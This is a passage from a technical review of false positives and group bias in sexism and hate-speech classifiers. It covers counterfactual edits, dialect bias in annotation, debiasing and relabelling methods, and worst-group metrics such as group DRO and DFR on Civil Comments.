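| EXIST posts | original | 0.57 | 16% | 64% |
| EXIST posts | with edits | 0.65 | 37% | 33% |
| HateCheck, women | original | 0.49 | 32% | 57% |
| HateCheck, women | with edits | 0.53 | 49% | 41% |
| Training source | original | 0.81 | 21% | 17% |
| Training source | with edits | 0.76 | 41% | 9% |

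On the EXIST posts, the classifier trained with edits caught about 365 more of the 1,178 sexist posts and wrongly flagged about 220 more of the 1,046 harmless ones. F1 rose because the additional correct flags outnumbered the additional false ones. A researcher estimating how common sexism is might accept that trade-off, but a platform that deletes flagged posts would delete more than twice as many harmless ones as it would with the classifier trained without edits.

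F1 also doesn't show how much of the change comes from flagging more texts. We can check this by subtracting the share of harmless texts flagged from the share of sexist texts flagged, which gives zero for a classifier that flags at random. On the EXIST posts, the difference rose from 20 points to 30, so the classifier became better at telling sexist posts from harmless ones. On HateCheck it went from 11 points to 10, so the edits only made the classifier flag more texts of both kinds, even though F1 improved. On texts from the training source, the difference fell from 62 points to 50.

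### How an edit raises the weight of "women"

Extra harmless examples can cause more false positives because of which words the edits change. In logistic regression, a training text changes a word's weight in proportion to the prediction error and the number of times the word appears in the text. In an invented example, a worker edits the sexist sentence "women are bad at maths" to "people are bad at maths". If the classifier starts by giving both sentences a 0.5 probability of being sexist, the sexist one raises the weight of each of its words by 0.5 units and the harmless one lowers the weight of each of its words by 0.5. These changes cancel for "are", "bad", "at" and "maths", leaving "women" with a higher weight and "people" with a lower one.

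If the worker had written "women are good at maths" instead, "women" would have appeared in both versions, so its effect would have cancelled out and the weight of "bad" would have gone up. An edit therefore trains the classifier to rely on the words the worker changed, and the quickest way to make a sexist sentence harmless is often to remove the word for women.

The weights that Samory's team published fit this account. After training with edits, the weight of "girl" rose from 2.94 to 3.28 and that of "man" from 2.05 to 2.80, and "women" entered the top five at 3.19. "People" became stronger evidence against sexism, going from −1.11 to −1.77, and "kid" and "person" joined it. Samory and colleagues saw this as progress because the classifier had dropped accidental cues such as "kat" and "rt", the mark of a quoted tweet, but a weight of 3.19 on "women" is also likely to make it flag harmless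 tweets about women. The word "sexist" remained the strongest cue and its weight rose from 3.83 to 4.57, which probably makes the classifier more likely to flag complaints about sexism.

Sen and colleagues tested the explanation by separating edits to gendered or identity words from other edits, such as adding a negation. They trained classifiers on data in which a fifth of the examples were edited, using one kind of edit, the other, or equal parts of both. On HateCheck, the classifiers trained on data whose edits changed only gendered or identity words had high false positive rates for both sexism and hate speech. For hate speech, mixing the two kinds of edit reduced false positives without lowering F1.

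In sexism detection, the mixture modestly reduces the extra false positives that come with edits. On texts from the training source, BERT's false positive rate was 21% without edits, 29% with edits to gendered words, 27% with other edits and 25% with the mixture.

Hate speech detection was one exception. On the full HateCheck suite, training on edited texts lowered BERT's false positive rate from 24% to 8% and its false negative rate from 35% to 13%, and raised F1 from 0.67 to 0.88. Expert annotators had edited hateful texts to make them harmless, and vice versa, and 55% of the edits changed emotion words. The classifier could therefore learn that "adore" and "hate" matter next to a group name, and it stopped flagging statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". HateCheck has many short statements like this. On real tweets with identity terms, the same edits raised the false positive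 rate from 36% to 43%, so the exception is probably due in large part to the style of the test.

### Is a gendered word a shortcut?

In a sexism detector, "football" is clearly a shortcut, but "women" is harder to classify because sexism is prejudice based on sex, and a text that never mentions anyone's sex is less likely to express it. Samory's team gave this as the reason their simple gendered-word rule did so well. Sen and colleagues go further and call gendered words a "core" feature of sexism rather than an accident of data collection. They add that these words are confounding, because people mention gender for many other reasons, including to report sexism they have encountered.

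Deletion experiments support the view that the words are useful evidence. In *Is My Model Biased?*, Godoy and Tommasel removed single words from a misogyny detector's input. Removing "women" slightly improved the overall AUC, which suggests that the word was a harmful cue. But the detector got worse on tweets that contain the word, which the change should have helped. Among those tweets, the AUC for separating misogynous from harmless ones fell from 0.61 to 0.57. The AUC for separating misogynous tweets with the word from harmless tweets without it fell from 0.61 to 0.51, close to chance.

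Godoy and Tommasel also caution against using word counts to infer which words a detector relies on. Many words that were far more common in misogynous texts contributed little to the detector's decisions.

Gardner's strict definition of a competency problem would make every single word a shortcut, including "women". This seems too strict for sexism detection, where the label depends partly on whom a remark targets. Balkır's team drew a more useful distinction between necessity and sufficiency. A sexism detector may reasonably need some sign that a remark is about women before flagging it, but it is taking a shortcut if that sign alone is enough. A list of words can't distinguish these cases because the word is the same in both, so developers have to check how the classifier labels harmless texts that contain it.

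"Get back to the kitchen" can be sexist without any gendered word, and a detector that requires one will miss it. Whether replacing "women" with "men" preserves the label depends on how the dataset defines that label. Samory's team included prejudice against men, so the label should often stay the same. Other datasets count only abuse of women, and there gender swapping adds wrongly labeled examples to the training data. Harmless sentences should stay harmless after a swap under either definition, so the gap in false positives is a sounder measure than the gap in misses.

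### Edits written by language models

Having people edit thousands of texts is slow and expensive. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) asked whether language models could do it instead. They compared human edits with those of ChatGPT, Flan-T5 (a smaller, openly available model) and Polyjuice (a version of GPT-2 built to produce altered sentences).

Two of the researchers read 300 of the machine-written edits of sexist texts, 100 from each model, and found that 57% had not removed the sexism. ChatGPT failed in 14% of its edits, and the other two models failed in nearly four out of five. Flan-T5, for instance, changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which reverses the stereotype without removing it. A developer who uses such edits without checking them adds sexist texts to the training data with the label "not sexist". ChatGPT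 did worse on hate speech, where it failed 42% of the time.

ChatGPT also changed more of each text than people did, about 12 words per sexist text on average compared with between two and three. For example, it turned a remark about disliking female engineering teachers into one saying the writer had no preference between female and male teachers. Comparing the original and the edited version no longer isolates the part that made the text sexist, because too much else has changed.

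The researchers trained RoBERTa classifiers with each kind of edit and tested them on datasets from other sources. Human edits gave better results than edits from any single model, though ChatGPT's edits came close. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best.

These comparisons used F1. In the 2022 experiments, F1 also rose, but false positives more than doubled. There is reason to expect more false positives here too, because ChatGPT and the human editors both favoured deleting gendered words. Sen and colleagues warn that effective edits tend to strengthen the link between identity terms and the harmful label, and they advise against using the classifiers for moderation without human oversight.

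### Errors in more recent systems

Later sexism detectors seem to miss sexist comments more often than they wrongly flag other comments, at least on varied data. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition with 84 ranked systems, which used 20,000 comments from Reddit and Gab, 24% of them sexist. The organisers combined six ways of choosing comments to avoid the narrow topics that keyword search brings in, and women trained as annotators labelled them. The best system had a macro F1 of 0.875.

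The ten best systems all misclassified the same 162 of the 4,000 test comments. About 100 of these were sexist comments that the systems missed, roughly 10% of the 970 in the test set, and 62 were harmless comments that they flagged as sexist, 2% of the 3,030. Each system also made other errors, so these rates are minimums.

Kirk and colleagues contrast this with HatEval, a 2019 competition on detecting hate speech against immigrants and women, where 89.1% of the three best systems' errors were false positives. They think the difference is due to their data, which contains many subtle kinds of sexism that share few words with open abuse. That is plausible, though better models may also have contributed.

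Two of the organisers read 100 of the shared errors and judged 24 to be labelling mistakes, leaving 52 misses and 24 false positives. The misses included backhanded compliments, irony and slang. One was a joke about a smart car that won't start when "the wife" is in the driving seat, so a household word was not enough to get it flagged. The false positives included a complaint that women have to entertain men to avoid being attacked, a neutral description of an anti-feminist movement, and criticism of what one particular woman had done. All three discuss women or sexism in words that also appear in sexist comments. Spreading the word "women" more evenly across the labels would probably not fix such errors, because the classifier has to detect whether the writer endorses a sexist attitude.

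Results on other material are similar. The classifiers in *Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa* had slightly higher precision than recall, so they were a little better at avoiding false alarms than at finding sexism. In the newer language models that Wang and Song tested, missed hate speech against women was a bigger problem than false positives on group names.

Detectors can miss sexism much more often in formal language. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) used a language model to label sexism in parliamentary speeches. The model's recall was between 0.43 and 0.46, so it missed more than half of what people had labeled sexist. The speeches are long and their rhetoric is old-fashioned, and agreement on the labels was low, with a kappa below 0.4. The paper therefore repeated its main analysis on 300 speeches, using only the labels that people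 had agreed on, and found the same pattern.

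## Dialect and stereotypes in the labels that people assign

Most remedies described so far assume that the training labels are correct and try to stop the classifier from relying on the wrong words. That assumption fails if the annotators relied on those words themselves. In African American English (AAE), a dialect common among black Americans, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". An annotator who doesn't know the dialect may label the sentence offensive, and a classifier that flags it is then reproducing its training labels.

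### Flagging rates by dialect

Twitter doesn't record its users' dialect, so researchers estimate it from the words in a tweet. The usual tool is a program that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built in 2016 from US census data and about 60 million tweets with known locations. It learned which words are typical of areas with different racial and ethnic populations, and it estimates how likely a tweet is to be in African American English (AAE) or in "white-aligned" English.

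Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, applied the program to the Founta tweets and to about 25,000 tweets that Davidson and others had released in 2017. Crowdworkers had labelled both sets. The estimated probability of AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson data and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta data. Leaving out every tweet that contained a given word hardly changed these correlations, so no single word accounted for them.

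They then trained a neural network on each dataset and compared its errors on held-out tweets:

| Training data | Wrongly called offensive or abusive, AAE | Wrongly called offensive or abusive, white-aligned | Wrongly called harmless, AAE | Wrongly called harmless, white-aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson | 46.3% | 9.0% | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | 26.0% | 4.5% | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Both kinds of error favour white-aligned English. Overall accuracy does not show this, because the Davidson classifier got 94.3% of the AAE tweets right and only 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. With so few errors on the AAE tweets, a false positive rate of 46.3% is possible only if annotators had labelled at least 87% of the AAE test tweets offensive. The rate is therefore calculated from the small number of AAE tweets that they had not labelled offensive.

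Davidson and colleagues ran classifiers on ordinary tweets, which nobody had selected for offensiveness. They chose users whose tweets were, on average, at least 80% typical of black or of white users, and trained a logistic regression on each of five datasets. These are some of the shares of tweets flagged:

| Training data | Label | Language typical of black users | Language typical of white users |
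| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Davidson | hate | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Founta | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Founta | hate | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Golbeck | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Waseem (labelled by activists) | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

These tweets have no toxicity labels, so the gaps could partly reflect real differences in how often the two groups write something abusive. To allow for this, the researchers also compared only tweets containing the same word, either "b\*tch" or the form of a racial slur that many black speakers use casually. They report that the disparities mostly persisted but were smaller. The Davidson and Founta classifiers, though, flagged nearly every tweet with either word, whoever wrote it, so the remaining difference was mainly in which label a tweet got.

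The two words occur in about 4% of the black-aligned tweets and 0.65% of the white-aligned ones. This difference can explain only about 3 points of the 14- or 15-point gap, so the rest must come from other features of the language.

Keyword search also contributes to this problem. Davidson and colleagues note that African American English (AAE) is over-represented in the 2017 dataset because the search terms used to collect it included words that AAE speakers use often. Measuring how much the annotators contribute requires changing what they know while keeping the tweets the same.

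### Telling annotators the likely dialect

Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group saw only the tweets, another was also told each tweet's likely dialect, and a third was also told the author's likely race. Five workers from each group rated each tweet.

Workers given no extra information rated AAE tweets as possibly offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when they were told the dialect and to 30.1% when they were told the author's likely race. Workers found the tweets personally offensive 26.9% of the time without extra information and 18.0% of the time when told the likely race. The drop to 23.2% when they were told the dialect was not statistically significant.

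Since the tweets were the same, the difference must come from the annotators and their instructions. The instructions said that certain words, including the suffix "-ass", are considered harmless in AAE. The researchers acknowledge that some workers may have just followed this hint or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white, and the experiment had no independent standard for which labels were right. The team did not train a classifier on the new labels, so we don't know how many false positives they would prevent.

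### Stereotypes about the people mentioned

Annotators' views of the group a text is about may also influence their labels. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) uses a theory from social psychology in which stereotypes vary along two dimensions, warmth (such as friendliness) and competence (such as intelligence).

They asked 857 American adults to rate eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims and liberals, on an eight-point scale for each trait. The participants then labelled 56 posts from Gab that had divided earlier annotators. For each extra point of competence that participants gave a group, they labelled 3% more of the posts about it as hate speech, and their odds of disagreeing with other participants were about 25% lower. Warmth made no clear difference. (The paper's formula for disagreement actually counts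 agreements, which is presumably a slip.)

The team then turned to a corpus of 27,665 Gab posts that 18 trained annotators had labelled. It had no record of these annotators' beliefs, so it estimated stereotypes from word vectors built from Wikipedia:

Competence(g) = average of cos(g, w) over 192 words w associated with competence

The cosine similarity between a group's name and a word is higher when the two occur in similar contexts. The warmth measure uses a list of 184 words. Annotators disagreed more about posts mentioning groups that scored low on either measure.

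The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on this corpus, 100 times each, holding out a different random fifth of the posts for testing each time. All three produced more false positives for groups with low warmth or competence scores. For BERT, a one-point increase in competence was associated with about 20% fewer false positives. BERT wrongly flagged every harmless post that mentioned bisexual people, but only 3% of those that mentioned Buddhists.

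The results for missed hate speech are mixed. The preprint *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) tested only BERT and also found more misses for groups seen as incompetent. In the published version, RoBERTa had fewer misses for these groups.

These regressions show that stereotypes and false positives are correlated across groups in this corpus, but not that annotators' prejudice causes the false positives. Posts about groups with low competence scores were also more likely to be labelled hateful, perhaps because people on Gab attack those groups more. A classifier would then associate those groups' names with hate even if every label were correct, as happened with "gay" in the Wikipedia comments. The regressions adjust for how often a group is mentioned, but not for how often posts about it are hateful.

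The survey's participants gave fewer hate labels to posts about groups they considered incompetent. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to miss attacks on those groups rather than to flag harmless posts about them, so the survey doesn't fill this gap.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The highest competence score of any group was 0.22, so either the team rescaled the scores before fitting the last regression or a difference of one point is far larger than any real difference between groups. Each post appeared in about 20 of the 100 test sets, so the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the result.

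### Debiasing that keeps the labels

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues tried several automatic debiasing methods that had worked on other language tasks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the Founta tweets, leaving out spam and merging "hateful" and "abusive" into one toxic class.

Some of the methods filter out easy examples, on the theory that a classifier can get those right by using a shortcut. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on different parts of the data, discards the tweets that most of them label correctly, and repeats this until the dataset is small enough. DataMaps instead tracks one model's confidence in each tweet's label during training. A tweet is "hard" if that confidence stays low and "ambiguous" if it fluctuates. In each case the researchers kept a third of the data.

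Another method, Learned-Mixin, uses all the data but trains the classifier alongside a small model whose only input is the estimated dialect, and combines their predictions during training. When dialect alone predicts the label, the combined prediction is already good, so having the main classifier learn the same cue would improve it little. After training, the researchers discard the small model and use the main classifier alone.

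The table includes a comparison with relabelling. The last two columns come from a separate set of tweets whose authors had reported their race.

| Training data or method | F1 | False positive rate, AAE | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tweets, ordinary training | 92.3 | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Beside a dialect-only model | 92.3 | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
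| Random third | 92.2 | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% |
| Third kept by AFLite | 91.9 | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Ambiguous third | 92.5 | 16.0% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| Hard third | 92.6 | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| All tweets, some AAE tweets relabelled | 91.6 | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

AFLite and the dialect-only model barely changed the false positive rate. Training on the hard third lowered it by three points without reducing F1, but the gap between black and white authors only fell from 5.4 to 5.3 points.

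The same filter worked better on neutral identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim", where it cut the false positive rate from 10.2% to 6.3%. Training the classifier alongside a model whose only input was swear words cut the false positive rate on tweets containing those words from 65% to 44%. But this training also lowered F1 from 92.3 to 85.6 and raised the false positive rate for identity terms to 14.0%.

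None of these methods changes a label. Suppose that annotators wrongly label 20 out of 100 harmless AAE tweets as toxic. A classifier that reproduces the labels perfectly will flag those 20, yet its measured false positive rate will be zero, because the test counts only the other 80 as harmless. Filtering may remove some of the 20 from training, but it cannot identify which labels are wrong. It may even be more likely to keep the mislabelled tweets, because they are hard examples for a model that has learned to recognise real abuse. Training beside a dialect-only model makes the classifier less likely to learn from dialect, but training still penalises it for calling any of the 20 harmless.

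### Relabelling by translation

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the toxicity labels on tweets in African American English (AAE). They assumed that a tweet should keep its label when translated into white-aligned English. They gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, four example translations and had it translate AAE tweets labelled toxic. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. One tweet relabelled this way said that somebody needed anger management.

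This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84%. After retraining, the false positive rate on AAE tweets was 12.7%, and the gap between black and white authors had narrowed to 3.7 points. F1 fell by 0.7, but the test set still had the old labels, so some of the decisions newly counted as errors may be correct.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that relabelling works much better than automatic debiasing. The evidence supports this, but not strongly. Relabelling beat the hard third by only one percentage point on AAE tweets. The racial comparison used 12,000 tweets, of which about 1,100 came from African Americans if the tweets were spread evenly across authors. The drop from 12.6% to 10.6% would then be roughly 20 tweets.

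GPT-3 also sometimes removed swear words when translating, which makes a tweet look milder whatever its dialect. The classifiers used to judge the translations were trained on the Founta labels, so they could repeat other errors in those labels. The researchers warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE, and recommend recruiting annotators who speak the dialect.

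### Dialect as a stand-in for race

Dialect is a weak proxy for race, so the dialect results may not show racial bias. Many African Americans don't write in AAE, and some people who do are not African American. Sap's team found a correlation of only 0.21 between the estimated probability of AAE and writers' self-reported race. Davidson and colleagues point out that the estimate may also be partly circular, because the program may identify black-aligned language by some of the same words that annotators consider abusive.

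The gap in predicted offensiveness is smaller when tweets are grouped by their writers' self-reported race instead of by dialect. Sap's classifier trained on the Davidson tweets gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. By self-reported race, the averages were 20.0% for Black users and 13.5% for white users. The ratio falls from 2.1 to 1.5, so the dialect figures overstate the racial difference.

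These comparisons assume that black and white authors are equally likely to write something toxic, because the tweets with self-reported race have no toxicity labels. The objection to using dialect as a proxy for race also matters for judging remedies, since in Zhou's experiment the hard third reduced bias as measured by dialect but barely changed the racial gap. But a harmless tweet flagged for its dialect is a false positive whatever the author's race, so the results on dialect stand even if one rejects it as a proxy.

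### Training on disagreement

When annotators disagree about a text, a majority vote leaves the disagreement out of the classifier's training data. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested whether keeping the individual votes helps. Their dataset has 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects (Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan). Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist. All three annotators agreed on 65.9% of the comments.

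The researchers fine-tuned two Arabic language models in three ways, using majority labels, soft labels, or each annotator's own labels. If two of the three annotators consider a comment sexist, the majority label is "sexist" and the soft label is a two-thirds probability that the comment is sexist. The third approach, called "perspectivist", gives the model a separate output for each annotator and trains it to predict all three votes.

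The distance 2|s − ŝ| measures how far a model's predicted share of sexist votes, ŝ, is from the actual share, s. On average it fell from 0.508 with majority labels to 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with perspectivist training. Macro F1 stayed between 0.751 and 0.755. Soft labels mostly brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on disputed comments and moved them further away on unanimous ones, as one would expect if the model had only become less confident overall. None of the models could reliably predict which comments people would dispute.

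This doesn't show that training on disagreement reduces false positives. The study analyses false positives in detail only for models that gave a single verdict of sexist or not sexist, and that analysis is mainly descriptive. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model that classified the comments from written instructions, flagged too many as sexist even when it had the annotators' definition of sexism. The researchers examined 89 comments that it wrongly flagged and both fine-tuned models classified correctly. Of these, 35 gave religious or modesty advice and 22 were neutral debate about gender roles, money or law. All three annotators had labelled 23 of the 35 advice comments "not sexist", so most of those errors were on comments the annotators agreed about.

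Earlier results on accuracy were somewhat more encouraging. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite AnnoBERT, which takes annotators' characteristics into account and improved hate speech detection, especially where annotators disagreed. But keeping every annotator's vote can't correct a prejudice they all share. If all three annotators read a dialect as rude, the soft label is 100% toxic, the same as the majority label. Bazaid and Zubiaga reduced that risk for dialect by recruiting annotators who were born and still lived in the country where each dialect is spoken.

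## Civil Comments: protecting the groups on which a classifier does worst

Most of the tests for false positives described so far used artificial sentences or news articles, because an ordinary test set has too few comments about any one group. Civil Comments, a collection of readers' comments on online articles, is large enough to avoid this problem. Crowdworkers also marked the groups mentioned in many of the comments, so researchers can count a classifier's errors on real comments about Muslims, for example, without guessing which words to search for.

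### Marking who a comment mentions

Borkan, Dixon and others at Jigsaw released the marked comments with *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. The collection has 1.8 million comments labelled for toxicity. For 450,000 of them, crowdworkers also answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a list. People can recognise mentions that a word list would miss, such as "same-sex marriage". Jigsaw used earlier models to preselect some of the 450,000 comments as likely to mention a group, so they are not a random sample.

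In Civil Comments, 8.0% of all comments are toxic. The share is 13.7% among comments that mention women, 15.0% for men, 22.8% for heterosexual people and 28.4% for homosexual people. The imbalance seems smaller than on Wikipedia, where more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, but mentioning a group still predicts the label. The high share for heterosexual people suggests that arguments about sexuality attract abuse whichever group a comment names.

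### Ranking a group against the background

To replace pinned AUC, Borkan and colleagues proposed three AUCs that don't depend on what share of a group's comments are toxic. They differ only in where the toxic ("positive") and harmless comments come from. The "background" is every comment that doesn't mention the group.

| Measure | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subgroup AUC | mention the group | mention the group |
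| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | mention the group | background |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | background | mention the group |

Suppose that a classifier gives eight comments these scores:

| Comments | Harmless | Toxic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mention gay people | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.9 |
| Background | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.8 |

Among the comments that mention gay people, both toxic ones score higher than both harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1. The BNSP AUC is also 1, because the toxic comments that mention gay people (0.7 and 0.9) score higher than the harmless background comments (0.1 and 0.2). The BPSN AUC compares the harmless comments that mention gay people (0.4 and 0.6) with the toxic background comments (0.5 and 0.8). It is 0.75, because three of the four pairs are in the right order and the fourth has the harmless comment at 0.6 above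 the toxic one at 0.5. To catch that toxic comment, a platform also has to flag the harmless one.

A low BPSN AUC therefore suggests false positives, while a low BNSP AUC suggests missed abuse. If the toxic comment at 0.7 had scored 0.15 instead, the BNSP AUC would be 0.75, and any threshold low enough to flag that comment would also flag the harmless background comment at 0.2.

On Jigsaw's template sentences, the first version of Perspective had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for "homosexual", but its BPSN AUC was 0.43, meaning that a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it 57% of the time. In a later version, trained with added harmless texts, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

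A group's harmless comments can also score too high even when none of them outscores a toxic comment. The paper adds two measures to detect such shifts, one comparing harmless comments only with other harmless comments and the other comparing toxic comments only with other toxic ones. By the first measure, the later version of Perspective scored a harmless template sentence with "black" higher than a harmless one without it about 82% of the time, although its BPSN AUC for the word was 1.0. This shift makes no difference to a platform that deletes everything above a well-chosen threshold, but it could matter to one that sorts comments by score.

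Real comments were a harder test of Jigsaw's remedy than the templates had been. The later version of Perspective did better for most groups on comments of under 100 characters, but its performance on comments of all lengths hardly changed. This is roughly what one would expect, because most of the harmless texts Jigsaw had added were short, to correct an imbalance that was worst among short comments. Performance did not improve on comments about black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no texts.

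### Sixteen groups and one number

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) turned the 450,000 marked comments into a benchmark that researchers still use. They split the comments by article, so that no article's comments appear in both the training and test data. They also merged the smaller identities, which left eight: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White.

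Each of the eight identities defines two groups, the harmless comments that mention it and the toxic comments that mention it, for a total of 16. The groups overlap, so the harmless comment "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" belongs to two of them. Comments that mention none of the identities belong to no group and count only towards average accuracy.

The benchmark's main score is worst-group accuracy:

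Worst-group accuracy = min over i and y of P( f(x) = y | x mentions identity i and has label y )

The score is one minus the highest of 16 error rates, which are false positive rates for the groups of harmless comments and false negative rates for the groups of toxic ones. Koh and colleagues split the groups by label because a classifier can be equally accurate on two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other.

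Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, in the ordinary way. It classified 92.2% of test comments correctly on average, but only 56.0% in its worst group. The low accuracies were on toxic comments, so these errors were missed toxic comments rather than false positives. For example, accuracy was 57.4% on toxic comments that mention other religions. Toxic comments are a small minority of the training data, so missing them adds little to the average loss.

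The researchers then showed the classifier toxic and harmless comments equally often during training. This method uses no information about identities, yet it raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. Average accuracy fell to 89.8%, adding about 3,200 errors on the 133,782 test comments. The rebalanced classifier presumably missed fewer toxic comments, so it must have wrongly flagged more than 3,200 additional harmless ones.

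The benchmark paper gives detailed results for a similar classifier, trained to do equally well on toxic and harmless comments. The table shows the classifier's error rates, calculated from the reported accuracies, along with the share of toxic comments for each identity in the test data.

| Identity mentioned | Toxic share | Harmless comments wrongly flagged | Toxic comments missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
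| Black | 32% | 27.8% | 20.4% |
| White | 28% | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Muslim | 23% | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Male | 15% | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Other religions | 15% | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| Female | 14% | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| Christian | 9% | 7.4% | 30.8% |

The false positive rates follow the toxic shares almost exactly, and the classifier tends to miss fewer toxic comments about groups with higher toxic shares. We would expect this from a classifier that treats a mention of a group as evidence of toxicity in proportion to how often such comments are toxic. This behavior also explains why harmless comments about white people are wrongly flagged nearly as often as those about black people. Other explanations are possible, though. Koh and colleagues point out that people may disagree more about comments on some groups, which would make those labels noisier and prevent any classifier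 from doing equally well on all groups.

Of the 16 groups, the classifier does worst on toxic comments about Christians. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on that group alone, so cutting only the false positive rate on comments about black people, from 27.8% to 10%, would not change it. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the score weights false positives and misses equally, and suggest that a platform might weight them differently or move the threshold.

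### Minimising the worst group's loss

Instead of only balancing the labels, developers can train directly for the worst group. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) does this. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replace the average loss with the largest group loss:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, and L_g is the average loss on the training texts in group g. If one group has a loss of 1.2 and another 0.2, only the 1.2 counts toward the training objective, so lowering the 0.2 further does not improve it.

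Switching abruptly from one worst group to the next makes training unstable, so the algorithm gives each group a weight q_g and changes the weights gradually. The weights add up to 1. After computing the loss L on some texts from a group, the algorithm multiplies that group's weight by e^(ηL), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1 again. It then adjusts the model in proportion to the group's weight. If two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 1.2 and 0.2, an exaggerated step size of 1 changes their weights to about 0.73 and 0.27.

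Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises its training data, because every group's training loss then approaches zero and no group is left to prioritise. Sagawa and colleagues saw this with BERT on the MNLI sentence pairs, which they grouped by label and by whether a negation word was present. After long training, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.4%, barely above the 65.7% from ordinary training. With early stopping, group DRO reached 77.7% and ordinary training 66.0%, while group DRO's average accuracy was only about a point lower.

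Group DRO helps much less on Civil Comments. Koh and colleagues tried it with groups defined by the label and by whether a comment mentions black people, and it did not do significantly better than balancing the labels. Accuracy improved slightly on comments about black people but fell on harmless comments about LGBTQ people and some other groups. Using all 512 combinations of label and identities didn't help either.

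### Refitting only the last layer

Group DRO assumes that the whole network has to learn differently. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that a network often learns the right features anyway but gives the shortcut too much weight in its last layer. Their best evidence comes from photographs of waterbirds and landbirds in which 95% of the training birds had their usual background. An ordinary network got 73.8% right in its worst group. The same network got 93.7% when the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, so it had evidently learned what the birds look like.

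Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), starts with ordinary training on all the data. The developers then throw away the last layer and keep the rest of the network fixed. For each text in a smaller set, balanced across groups, the network produces a list of numbers z (768 of them for BERT), and a logistic regression learns to predict the label from these:

min over w and b of Σ ℓ(y, p) + λ Σ |w_j|, where p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·z + b))

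The left-hand sum is the usual loss over the balanced texts, with y as the correct label. λ sets the strength of the penalty on the right, which pushes unhelpful weights to exactly zero. This matters when there are few texts and many features. In the balanced texts, a mention of gay people no longer predicts toxicity, so features that only detect such mentions get little weight.

To balance the set, Kirichenko and colleagues keep all of the smallest group and draw the same number of texts from each of the others. Because groups overlap on Civil Comments, they assign each comment to the smallest group it belongs to. The comment about bicycle licensing would probably count as an LGBTQ comment, since there are slightly fewer harmless comments about LGBTQ people than about black people. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

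The table combines DistilBERT results from Koh and colleagues with BERT results from Kirichenko and colleagues, so small differences between the two sources mean little.

| Source | Training | Comments that need identity marks | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koh | Ordinary | none | 56.0% | 92.2% |
| Koh | Balanced labels | none | 69.2% | 89.8% |
| Kirichenko | Ordinary | none | 55.6% | 92.1% |
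| Kirichenko | Group DRO | all training comments | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| Kirichenko | DFR | validation set only | 70.1% | 87.2% |

DFR did as well as group DRO with far fewer identity annotations and much less computation. But both beat balanced labels by less than a point in worst-group accuracy, and both had lower average accuracy. On this benchmark, most of the improvement seems to come from catching more toxic comments of every kind, and very little from knowing whom the comments mention.

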